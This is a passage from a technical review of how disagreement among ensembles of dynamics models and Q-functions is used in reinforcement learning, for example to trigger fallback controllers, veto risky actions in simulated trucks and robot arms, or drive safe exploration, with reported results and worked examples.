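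PSPO averaged 91.2 over 18 D4RL data sets, compared with 65.1 for MOReL and 88.2 for the strongest rival. But it also keeps the policy close to a reference policy that represents the recorded behaviour. Removing this constraint lowered scores by 5% to 79%, so some of the method's caution now comes from constraining the policy rather than from the dynamics model. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) likewise treats the dynamics model as a random variable, on the grounds that penalties at single points ignore how uncertainty about the dynamics affects long-term reward.

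Neither approach directly provides a handoff signal. On HalfCheetah, PSPO's weights were so uneven that the ten models often counted as fewer than two, so a trigger using the same weights would have little disagreement to measure. PSPO's predicted reward also stayed above the true reward during training, whereas MOReL is designed to underestimate it.

Penalties for disagreement are still used elsewhere. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) trained bargaining strategies from recorded games and penalised the largest pairwise disagreement. They measured disagreement in predicted rewards because this worked better in their experiments than using predicted next states. For a robot, such a score would not reflect the swinging cable unless the cable affected the reward.

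### Halts that never reach the robot

MOReL halts only in imagined rollouts during training. The finished policy runs without the ensemble, the threshold or the HALT state. If a real car with this policy ended up on grass, nothing would stop it or call for help. MOReL is therefore not a handoff method, though it makes the car less likely to end up there.

The benchmark scores are total rewards, so they do not show how many halts were necessary, how many came too late, or what a supervisor would have done next. The threshold with the highest reward on Hopper need not be the safest, since a fall in a simulator only reduces the reward. A designer who considered a broken leg worse than that lost reward might choose a stricter threshold.

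Unlike a real stop, HALT freezes the imagined robot at once and keeps it frozen. A real Hopper that froze in mid-jump would fall over, and a car at 50 km/h needs room to brake. A run-time trigger therefore has to fire while a safe action is still available, and something has to carry out that action.

### Handing control to a fallback at run time

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) is an early example of acting on such uncertainty in the real world. A robot learning to avoid obstacles has to hit some of them, and fast collisions could destroy it. The paper's model estimates the probability of a collision and the uncertainty of that estimate, using networks trained on bootstrapped data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The robot moves slowly until the uncertainty falls, so that its early collisions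 are gentle. Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated and a real quadrotor and on a real radio-controlled car, and report that it reduced dangerous collisions during training. The method does not hand control to another controller when uncertainty is high.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a system that does hand over control. It relies on a world model, a dynamics model that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that state will change. At each step, a safety filter checks the action that the robot's ordinary policy proposes:

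1. Predict the latent state z′ that would follow the action.
2. Estimate V(z′), the smallest safety margin the robot would have from then on if it did everything possible to stay safe.
3. If V(z′) is above a small limit, carry out the action. Otherwise, carry out the action of a fallback policy trained to keep V as high as possible.

The ordinary policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes the check.

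The filter learns V inside the world model, so the model's errors can carry over to the filter. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the recordings never showed a car entering a forbidden zone. When the world model simulated the car driving in, the car jumped to a safe place on the next frame, and the filter learned to treat the zone as harmless.

Their remedy is to treat high disagreement as a kind of failure. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and a divergence between its members gives a score u, from which the members' predicted noise has been subtracted. The safety margin becomes

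margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ℓ(z) is negative for failures that the model recognises, ε is the threshold and κ is a scaling factor. Seo and colleagues set ε from held-out recordings by a method called conformal prediction. If ℓ is 0.8, κ is 1, ε is 1 and u is 1.5, the margin is −0.5, so the filter treats a state that looks safe as a failure.

Because V accounts for future states, the filter can intervene before the ensemble members disagree. For example, a car may be in a familiar state but moving too fast to avoid entering an unfamiliar one. V would already be low at that point, but a trigger that checked only the current disagreement would not fire.

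Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car, using 1,000 safe recordings and no examples of failure. With the calibrated threshold, it recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut recognition of unsafe states to 43%, so a modest calibration error could cause the filter to miss most of them.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions, and its last column shows the share of actions that the filter replaced.

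| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding the divergence cut failures from 30% to 20%, but the filter replaced about five times as many actions. Using the plain variance led to even fewer failures, though the small difference could be due to chance, and it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The choice of score therefore mattered less for safety than for whether the robot could finish its task. A fallback program can replace 38% of actions, but a human supervisor who had to do so would be close to operating the arm full-time.

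Seo and colleagues also tried the filter on a physical robot arm playing Jenga, using a world model trained on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. When a person steered the arm remotely, the filter allowed careful tilting and pulling but corrected erratic movements. The researchers then replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen, and the tower fell less often with the disagreement score than without it. Because the commands were fixed, this test did not capture how a person might react if the robot arm suddenly moved differently, such as by correcting course or fighting the filter.

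The fallback also depends on the world model whose errors it is meant to guard against, because it learned to be safe inside that model. All the ensemble members receive their input from the model's image encoder, so if the encoder leaves out a thin wire across the table, the wire cannot make their predictions disagree. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar states. They guarantee that familiar recordings will rarely exceed the threshold, but not that the robot will avoid failure.

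## Experiments with value-function ensembles as a measure of risk

Unlike dynamics models, which can disagree about irrelevant details such as the swinging cable, Q-functions disagree only when they predict different amounts of future reward. Their disagreement can therefore reveal uncertainty about consequences well beyond the next step. When a truck is about to pull out at a junction, its dynamics models may agree closely on where it will be a second later, while its Q-functions disagree about whether the crossing will end in a crash.

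### Doubt and chance

A Q-function has no labelled answers to learn from, because the total reward depends on everything that happens later. Training instead moves its estimate towards a target:

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since the target contains an estimate for the next state, errors in that estimate spread to earlier states.

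Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten bootstrapped Q-functions to drive a truck on a simulated motorway:

1. Give each member its own random starting weights and its own store of experience.
2. At the start of each run, pick one member at random and drive by its highest-scoring actions until the run ends.
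3. Add each new experience to each member's store with probability 0.5.
4. Update every member on a sample from its own store, using its own target.

Each member also includes a randomised prior function, which helps the members to keep disagreeing far from their data.

The distinction between epistemic uncertainty (doubt) and aleatoric uncertainty (chance) also applies to returns. Suppose a truck crossing a blind junction earns 10 if the road is clear and −10 if it hits a car, and a car appears one time in ten. The average return is 8, with a standard deviation of 6. With enough practice, every ensemble member would output 8, so disagreement would be zero even though one crossing in ten ends in a crash.

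In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained a network to predict the whole distribution of returns at a blind junction with little traffic. It learned to cross at full speed, although its predictions included a small chance of a collision, and it crashed in 10.8% of test runs. When they trained it to maximise the average of the worst half of its predicted returns, collisions fell to 0.1%, but the average crossing took 24.0 seconds instead of 15.8.

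Their full method trains an ensemble of such networks and computes separate variances for doubt and chance. Disagreement can come from limited data or unstable training, so even a large disagreement does not establish danger. For this reason, *BCPPO* (2026), which trains agents under cost limits, uses disagreement only to mark predictions that call for caution.

### Choosing, vetoing and handing over

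A common rule scores each action by the members' mean estimate μ minus a multiple k of their standard deviation σ:

L = μ − kσ

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry, and five Q-functions give these estimates:

| Action | Five estimates | μ | σ | L if k = 1 | L if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 12, 4, 11, 3, 10 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | −7.0 |
| Follow | 6, 7, 6, 7, 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 4.7 |

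The car overtakes when k is 0 and follows the lorry once k exceeds about 0.46. So far, k has changed only which action the car chooses. A handoff also requires a minimum acceptable score. With a minimum of 5 and k at 1, the rule rejects overtaking but allows following. With k at 4, it rejects both, and the car has to hand off control. The rule would also reject an action that every member scored at exactly 4, so this trigger responds to poor expected outcomes as well as to disagreement among members. ThriftyDAgger's risk test uses a single estimate of success, so it can respond only to poor expected outcomes.

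Taking the lowest of the members' estimates has much the same effect as subtracting k standard deviations from their mean. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) gives an approximation for the minimum that assumes the estimates follow a bell curve. Under this approximation, k is about 0.6 for two members, 1.2 for five, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. Reaching a k of 4 would take about 19,000 members, so subtracting the standard deviation explicitly is more practical for a designer who wants that much caution.

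*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the rule to costs instead of rewards. Its safety filter uses the highest of four cost estimates, which corresponds to a k of only about 1. The paper describes this as a heuristic that makes underestimating the cost less likely.

### Leave No Trace: checking that an action can be undone

A robot that learns by trial and error usually needs someone to put everything back after each attempt. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) instead trains two policies, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns the robot to its starting state. Before each forward action, the program scores the action with the reset policy's Q-functions. If the score is below a threshold, the program blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy. When a successful reset earns a reward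 of 1 and anything else earns 0, the score is roughly the probability that the robot can return to its starting state.

A person has to step in only if the reset policy fails a set number of times. In a simulated task where an arm could push a puck out of its own reach, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training and needed half as many manual resets. In a task where a HalfCheetah could run off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and earned more reward. Stricter thresholds prevented more failures. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

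The evidence that disagreement caused these gains is weaker. Eysenbach and colleagues compared three rules, which handed over control when the highest, the mean or the lowest of the members' estimates fell below the threshold. If disagreement mattered much, the rules should have given different results. They did in the grid world, where only the most permissive rule allowed efficient exploration at high thresholds. On the more realistic tasks, the choice of rule made little difference to resets or reward.

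A single network failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets, while larger ensembles, of up to 50 members, learned it with slightly fewer resets. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of an ensemble is a less biased estimate in new states, which comes from combining the networks rather than from reacting to their disagreement.

The reset policy is a fallback controller that is still learning, so it is least reliable early on, when the robot most needs it. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. Learning from such failures is acceptable when they leave a puck on the floor, but not when they could send a car off a cliff road.

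### Hoel's trucks and their backup policy

In the motorway experiment, Hoel and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to test each action separately. They divided the standard deviation of the action's ten value estimates by their mean and rejected the action if the ratio exceeded 0.02. If every action was rejected, the truck stayed in its lane and braked hard.

The truck had trained only among moving vehicles. In one test, it came up behind a stopped vehicle at 25 metres per second, with slower traffic blocking the next lane. The ensemble's mean estimate favoured maintaining speed, which would have caused a crash. But as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the sensors' 200-metre range, the ratio rose above the threshold and the truck braked in time. An ordinary agent with one Q-function braked too late and crashed.

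In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second in the truck's target lane. The ratio was above 0.025 for changing lanes but about 0.015 for staying in its lane and braking gently, so the truck waited and changed lanes after the car had passed. Vetoing only the lane change avoided an emergency stop. These two tests are examples and do not establish a failure rate.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the same rule to a car at a junction. The rule prevented every collision in 100 test runs with traffic like that in training, and most collisions when other cars drove faster. In one of the runs with familiar traffic, disagreement had risen sharply just when the car should have started braking. The researchers attribute such cases to rare events that the ensemble members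 had too little experience with to agree on.

The junction threshold was 0.2, ten times the motorway threshold. In each experiment, the researchers set the threshold just above the ratios they saw in familiar traffic. Because the ratio divides the standard deviation by the mean, it can also rise without any increase in disagreement. With a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the ratio is 0.125 if the mean is 0.8 but 1 if the mean is 0.1. The 2021 work uses variance instead, which avoids this problem but makes the threshold depend on the size of the rewards.

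The 2021 experiments also give the clearest collision rates. A truck had to cross a busy junction with a partly hidden view, and the simulated cars did not brake for it. Whenever a variance exceeded its limit, a backup policy stopped the truck before the junction. Each row gives the average for five separately trained ensembles tested on the same 1,000 runs.

| Limit applied | Collisions | Crossing time |
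|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Chance | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Chance, stricter | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Chance and disagreement | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Adding the disagreement limit to the looser chance limit removed the remaining collisions and made crossings only 1.7 seconds longer. Tightening the chance limit instead also removed them but added 24 seconds. Using disagreement to identify the last dangerous cases was therefore much more efficient, although the comparison rests on only about 15 collisions in 5,000 runs.

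Hoel and colleagues then raised the top speed of the other cars from 15 to 25 metres per second. Without a disagreement limit, collisions increased significantly. A strict limit kept them near zero, but more runs timed out with the truck still waiting. The ensemble detected the fast cars only if it had enough members and strong enough prior functions, although neither mattered much in familiar traffic.

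The backup policy can stop the truck only if there is room to brake before the junction. From 15 metres per second, stopping takes 37.5 metres at the truck's maximum braking of 3 metres per second squared. An alarm raised too late for the truck to stop in time has no effect. The backup policy then follows the agent's own recommendation, because stopping in the middle of the junction could cause more collisions.

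The tests outside the training conditions were also favourable to disagreement, because the simulator gave the networks the exact speed of every visible vehicle. A speeding car therefore produced an input that none of them had been trained on. A slippery road would have left those inputs unchanged, and Khan and Šiljak's results suggest that disagreement might then not have revealed the danger. Hoel and colleagues think a real vehicle would probably need a separate safety layer underneath.

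### Asking for advice while learning

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement to decide when a learning agent should ask for advice. The agent's network has five output modules, or heads, each of which estimates the value of every action. For each action, the agent calculates the variance of the heads' estimates. It then averages these variances and follows a demonstrator's advice when the average is above a threshold.

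In a small grid world with holes to avoid, the agent that asked for advice when uncertain had a limit of 700 advised steps. It learned as well as an agent whose demonstrator decided when to advise it, and it stopped asking before reaching the limit, while the other agent used all 700 steps. Both did better than agents that got advice at random times or not at all. In the video game Pong, the agent that asked when uncertain learned faster than all the others and again used less advice. The Pong result is weaker evidence because it comes from 20 repetitions and its error bands cover only 60% confidence.

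Neither test compared disagreement with another measure of uncertainty. In a master's thesis on the same kind of advice, Nuttall (2022) notes that researchers commonly use ensemble variance but have done little to compare it with alternatives.

Averaging over all actions can also cause needless requests for advice. Suppose the variance is 0.02 for three sensible actions and 0.5 for a fourth that the agent would never choose. The average is 0.14, above the grid-world threshold of 0.11, so the agent asks for advice. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this by checking only the action the agent intends to take. One version of its score measures how much the members disagree about the worst outcomes of that action, not just its average outcome.

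*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) tracked disagreement during training on several control tasks and found that it started high and generally fell as the members aligned. With a fixed threshold, requests may therefore become rarer partly because training has gone on longer, even if the members are converging on a shared error. Da Silva and colleagues recognise that a lack of requests is a good sign only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate.

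### Predicting a fall without preventing it

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents avoid a known danger in new places. In their first game, an agent must cross a five-by-five grid to reach a goal without stepping on lava. A single Q-function sometimes led the agent into lava on unfamiliar maps, even after training on 1,000 others. Averaging nine Q-functions made this significantly rarer. In one example, one Q-function in the ensemble would have moved the agent onto the lava, but the average gave a safe direction.

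In CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin, combining five agents reduced deaths little or not at all compared with a single agent. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a bad move in the grid is fatal at once, whereas a bad jump in CoinRun is fatal several steps later.

They then used the five agents' value estimates as an alarm, with the score

U = αμ + βσ

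where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, and α and β are adjustable weights. On 1,000 new levels, including σ made the alarm better at predicting a death one step ahead, at least for agents trained on only ten levels. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, and less for agents trained on more levels.

Kenton and colleagues propose using the alarm to call a person. But a character that has already jumped cannot avoid the lava, so a warning one step before it lands is useless. Disagreement added the most information at short range, when a supervisor could do the least to prevent the failure.

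### Members trained on the same target

A Q-function ensemble has a source of shared error that policies trained on demonstrations lack. Many methods compute one cautious target from the whole ensemble and train every member on it. If that target is wrong, all the members learn the same mistake.

Suppose five members value an unfamiliar state at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so that the standard deviation is about 2.8. A familiar state leads straight to it, with no reward on the way, and the discount factor γ is close to 1. If each member trains on its own target, their values for the familiar state also become about 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so a trigger can detect the disagreement one step in advance. If they all train on the mean minus one standard deviation, every member learns a value of about 3.2 for the familiar state. A trigger based on disagreement then doesn't fire until the robot reaches the unfamiliar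 state. The shared value is below the mean of 6, but it would still be far too high if the unfamiliar state were really worth −10.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, proved that shared targets can even turn caution into optimism. Let δ be the random difference between members that arises at each state-action pair, and let W be the weights with which training carries values back from later pairs to earlier ones. For very wide networks, and after many updates, the amounts subtracted from the average estimate are

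independent targets: √E[(Wδ)²]

shared targets: W√E[δ²]

The penalty is never negative with independent targets, but it can be with shared targets because W may contain negative weights. This happens when raising a network's value for one action lowers its value for another. Suppose a state-action pair has a spread of 1, and a later pair with a spread of 4 contributes to it with weight −0.5. With shared targets, the penalty is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so subtracting it raises an estimate that was meant to be cautious by 1. With independent targets, if the networks' differences at the two pairs are unrelated, the penalty is √(1² + (0.5 × 4)²), or about 2.2.

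Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems and discarded those in which the calculation could diverge. In 221 of the remaining problems, shared targets raised at least one estimate that they should have lowered.

Their own method, MSG, gives each member its own target and trains the policy on the mean minus four or eight standard deviations. They tested it on recordings of a four-legged robot wandering through mazes, with a reward only at the goal. With 64 members, it scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two data sets for the largest maze, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method they cite. Versions with shared targets, which differed from MSG by two lines of code, failed completely on the maze tasks.

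On easier running tasks with four-member ensembles, sharing the minimum as a target did as well as using independent targets. Sharing the mean minus a standard deviation did worse than using no ensemble. Independent targets therefore don't always do better, but they avoid a serious failure and take little programming.

Ensembles also can't supply missing data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG sometimes needed an extra penalty on actions missing from the data, especially when the recordings showed only an expert. The ensemble members then have no examples of bad actions to help them predict the consequences of others. Many robots learn from this kind of data, so Q-function disagreement alone may be a poor trigger for handing off control.

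### How many members caution needs

An and colleagues did the opposite and trained all members on a shared target, the lowest estimate in the ensemble. Adding members let them beat earlier methods on D4RL's running robots, with an average score of 84.5 over 18 data sets against 73.7 for CQL. But some Hopper data sets needed 200 to 500 Q-functions, while other data sets needed no more than five.

They traced the large numbers to members that respond alike to small changes in the action. Training makes the members agree on a recorded action a. If an action differs from it by a distance k in direction w, the variance of their estimates is approximately

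Var[Q(s, a + kw)] ≈ k² Var[w · ∇Q]

where ∇Q is the slope of a member's estimate as the action changes. Suppose five members have slopes of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 in some direction. One unit away from the recorded action, their estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.06. With slopes of 2, −1, 3, 0 and 1, it would be 1.4. A policy can drift in a direction where the slopes match without the ensemble registering any doubt.

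Their remedy, EDAC, penalises ensemble members for having similar slopes. It averaged 85.2 with fewer than 50 Q-functions on the Hopper tasks. This fits Abe and colleagues' finding that encouraging diversity can help when the outputs are numbers. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes large ensembles as necessary for stability and EDAC's diversity as a way to reduce the size needed.

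However, the evidence on large ensembles conflicts. When Ghasemipour and colleagues increased an ensemble with shared minimum targets from four members to 64, its performance dropped significantly on seven of 12 data sets, while MSG's stayed stable. The two groups used different implementations, which may explain part of the conflict. Both measured how well a policy learned from recordings. A handoff trigger may need fewer members, since ten were enough for Hoel's truck to detect speeding cars.

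## Disagreement as a reason to explore and as a reason to stop

Hoel's truck braked when its Q-functions disagreed. Other researchers train agents to seek out situations where their models disagree. Both groups treat disagreement as a sign of what the agent has not yet learned. That is a reason to avoid a situation if a mistake there would be serious, and to explore it if the agent can learn from it.

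### The two objectives

Let σ(s, a) be the disagreement about action a in state s, and λ a positive weight. An exploring agent and a cautious agent maximise

exploring: E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + λσ(sₜ, aₜ))]

cautious: E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λσ(sₜ, aₜ))]

Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar corridor or an untried ramp, and its reward is the distance it covers in the next few seconds. Four models predict that distance, and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions.

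| Route | Four predictions (m) | Mean | σ | Mean + σ | Mean − σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4.8, 4.8, 5.2, 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ramp | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

With λ at 0, both robots take the corridor. The bonus makes the exploring robot switch to the ramp once λ exceeds about 0.36, while the cautious robot still takes the corridor with λ at 1. *SOMBRL* (2025) describes both extremes for a method that adds model uncertainty to the task reward. The agent is greedy when the weight on uncertainty is zero, and it ignores the task and only explores as the weight approaches infinity.

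### Exploring by disagreement

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, took the idea from the 1992 work on querying by committee. They trained five dynamics models on bootstrapped data. In most of their experiments, the agent's only reward was the variance of the models' predictions.

An older exploration reward, usually called curiosity, is the model's prediction error, the gap between what it predicted and what happened. This reward fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a button displays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every press, however long the agent practises, and a curious agent may keep pressing forever. An ensemble's members all learn to predict about 0.5, so the variance between their predictions falls towards zero, and an agent rewarded for that variance no longer gains anything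 by pressing.

Pathak and colleagues compared prediction error and disagreement as rewards, first using pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After many examples, prediction error still gave a higher reward for the 1s, but disagreement had fallen almost to zero for both. In a simulated maze, agents using the two rewards did about equally well at finding a target, but the disagreement agent did better when the maze contained a television that showed random images at the press of a button.

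The researchers also let a real robot arm explore a table with three objects. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its test actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a curious robot. The gap between 67% and 1% reflects the training method as well as the reward. Disagreement does not depend on what happens next, so the researchers could adjust the policy directly through the models' equations, whereas the curious robot had to learn by trial and error.

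A handoff trigger relies on the same property, because it must produce a score before the robot acts. But insensitivity to randomness is a weakness in a trigger, as the earlier blind junction example showed.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to look further ahead. Its agent, Plan2Explore, trains its exploration policy on rollouts inside a world model, where five small networks predict the features of the next camera image. The agent can therefore plan a route to states it has never visited. The paper shows that the variance across the networks' predictions approximates the expected information gain, which is the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part due to noise. The networks all use the same fixed noise level, so only the spread of their predictions can raise the gain.

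Plan2Explore first explored with simulated robots for 3.5 million steps without any task. It then received a reward function for each of 20 tasks and trained a policy for each inside its world model, with no further practice. These policies averaged 564, compared with 489 after exploring by curiosity and 342 after random actions. An agent that had received each task's reward from the start averaged 695. Results varied widely by task. On swinging up a pendulum, Plan2Explore scored 793 and curiosity scored 57, but Plan2Explore did worse than random exploration on four tasks.

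Plan2Explore performed much better when it could plan further ahead. On eight tasks that allowed a little practice with the task reward, it averaged 644, while a version that could plan only one step beyond its data averaged 259. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the same kind of disagreement reward to pretraining a world model for driving. On a real car, this reward would encourage driving off the road and onto the grass, where the models disagree.

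### Returning to what the expert knew

Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, used the minus sign to correct the drift of cloned policies. Their method, DRIL, suits a learner that can practise but cannot ask the expert anything more. It works as follows:

1. Train five policies on bootstrapped samples of the demonstrations.
2. For any state and action, compute the variance of the probabilities that the five policies give to that action.
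3. Set a threshold at the 98th percentile of this variance on the demonstrations. The cost is −1 at or below the threshold and +1 above it.
4. Train a further policy, alternating between copying the demonstrations and practising to reduce the cost.

The threshold is much like one that triggers a handoff, but crossing it adds a penalty during training instead. The policy learns to move back towards states that the expert visited.

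Both the clipped penalty and the copying step improved DRIL's score. With three demonstrations of the video game Breakout, DRIL scored 287 and plain behaviour cloning scored 2.7. Using the raw variance as the penalty reduced DRIL's score to 71. Brantley and colleagues suggest that, because the raw penalty is never negative, the agent may learn to end the game early to avoid further penalties. Without the copying step, DRIL scored 78. An agent that only avoids disagreement can go back and forth between two familiar states forever.

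For cloning, the extra cost over the expert can be as high as T²ε. Brantley and colleagues prove a limit for DRIL that grows only in proportion to T:

extra cost ≤ 3uκεT

Here u is the most that one wrong action can worsen performance, as in DAgger's limit. The constant κ is the lowest value of α/β over all sets U of states. For a given U, α is the largest factor by which some policy could visit a state in U more often than the expert does, and β is the smallest variance among the ensemble members for any action in a state outside U.

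In the DRIL paper's example, the expert visits two of three states, and no policy can visit either of them more often, so α is 1. In the third state, each member's probability for an action is a random number between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/12, so κ is at most 12. If ε is 0.001, u is 1 and T is 1,000, the limit is 36 for DRIL and 1,000 for cloning, which is the worst possible total. For runs shorter than 36 steps, cloning has the lower limit.

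The proof assumes that the set of possible policies includes the expert's and that training gets within ε of the lowest achievable cost. It also requires the ensemble members to disagree wherever the expert has not been. If they agree about even one action in a state that the policy could reach but the expert never visits, κ is infinite and the proof gives no limit. Training neural networks on the same demonstrations does not guarantee that they will disagree in such states.

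DRIL beat cloning on most of six video games, often by a wide margin. On six simulated control tasks, where cloning was already strong, DRIL usually did about as well. The games took up to 20 million steps of practice. A physical robot would need other protection during such training, because DRIL penalises an unfamiliar state only after the agent has entered it.

### Both signs in one system

A robot that learns in the real world needs to explore without causing harm. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, give disagreement both jobs. They measure harm as a cost c, separate from the reward, such as 1 for each collision. During its exploration phase, ActSafe looks for the policy that solves

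maximise E[Σₜ σ(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to max over f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

where f ranges over the dynamics models that still fit the data, J_c(π, f) is the expected total cost of policy π if f is true, and d is the limit. Disagreement attracts the agent through the first part and restrains it through the second, because models that disagree more usually include a worse worst case.

Suppose the delivery robot may cause at most 1 unit of damage. The models disagree most about the ramp, where their worst prediction is 5 units. They disagree somewhat less about a sloping courtyard, where the worst prediction is 0.8, and hardly at all about the corridor. A pure explorer would take the ramp, and a purely cautious robot would take the corridor. ActSafe would cross the courtyard, because it is the route within the limit that the models disagree about most. What the robot learns there about slopes may bring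 the worst prediction for the ramp below 1, and it could then try the ramp too. In a second phase, ActSafe pursues the task's reward under the same limit.

ActSafe (As et al.) provably keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability, assuming smooth dynamics, a starting set of safe policies, and a model whose error bars contain the true dynamics. In two simulated tasks with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with a formula for their own uncertainty, ActSafe incurred no cost while learning. A version that planned with the average prediction incurred costs, as did a method that only explored. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

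For camera images, ActSafe used neural network ensembles, which the proof covers only if their error bars are reliable. The ensembles needed 200,000 steps of initial data collection, during which safety did not count. After that, ActSafe still sometimes broke the limit, but much less than earlier methods.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, come closest to a handoff. Their method, SOOPER, has a safe but mediocre policy as its fallback controller. When it trains the main policy, it adds disagreement to the reward. When it decides who should act, it adds disagreement to the cost. The fallback takes over if

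cost so far + γᵗQ_c(s, a) ≥ d

where Q_c estimates the total of c + λσ if the robot takes action a and the fallback then acts for the rest of the run. Ignoring the discount γ, suppose d is 10, the robot has already incurred 4, and the predicted remaining cost is 3. If disagreement adds 2, the sum is 9 and the main policy keeps control. If it adds 4, the sum is 11 and the fallback takes over. Like Leave No Trace, this rule checks whether a rescue would still work after the next action.

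In imagined rollouts, SOOPER ends the run where the real robot would hand off and gives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid a handoff only where its own expected reward is higher. MOReL's HALT state, by contrast, always carries a bad reward. In simulation, the number of SOOPER's handoffs fell during training. With a hand-written braking controller as the fallback, the robot stayed within the limit but learned more slowly.

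Wendl and colleagues also trained a physical radio-controlled race car to drive around tyres while making 60 decisions a second. In five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the fallback's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

An exploration bonus needs a well-chosen weight, so Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a minimum amount of uncertainty that the policy's run must include. The policy maximises reward while meeting this minimum and keeping its cost acceptable under every sampled model. The minimum has no effect if the highest-reward policy already meets it, and exploration ends once no safe policy can. When the agent learns only from recorded data, they set the minimum to zero, and they note that a designer could penalise uncertainty instead.

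Their guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth everywhere, a milder form of the assumption behind the earlier proofs. It does not cover the five neural networks they used on a race car. After learning from 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving, the car stayed within its limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres, in three repetitions of 75 episodes. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates incurred higher costs.

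Some methods treat disagreement about safety as a reason to explore. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to reduce excessive caution by exploring with a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the cost. This can find better policies sooner, but where ensemble members disagree about harm, the agent acts on the more favourable estimate.

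### What decides the sign

With the same disagreement about the ramp, whether the robot should try it depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose the ramp is equally likely to be fast (7 metres) or slow (1 metre), the corridor gives 5 metres, and the robot will make 100 more trips. Trying the ramp once loses 1 metre on average compared with the corridor, but gives an even chance of gaining 2 metres on every later trip, an average gain of 100 metres. If the slow case instead means that the robot falls and breaks, it has an even chance of losing 100 trips of 5 metres. That average loss of 250 metres outweighs the possible gain, so the robot should stay in the corridor.

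A robot that has stopped learning would lose the metre and gain nothing. Whether the agent will keep learning also explains why some methods reward disagreement in imagined rollouts and others penalise it, even though these rollouts carry no physical risk. Plan2Explore rewards it because the agent will visit the real states and correct its models. MOReL penalises it because the agent will collect no more data, so a model error that overestimates reward would remain in the policy.

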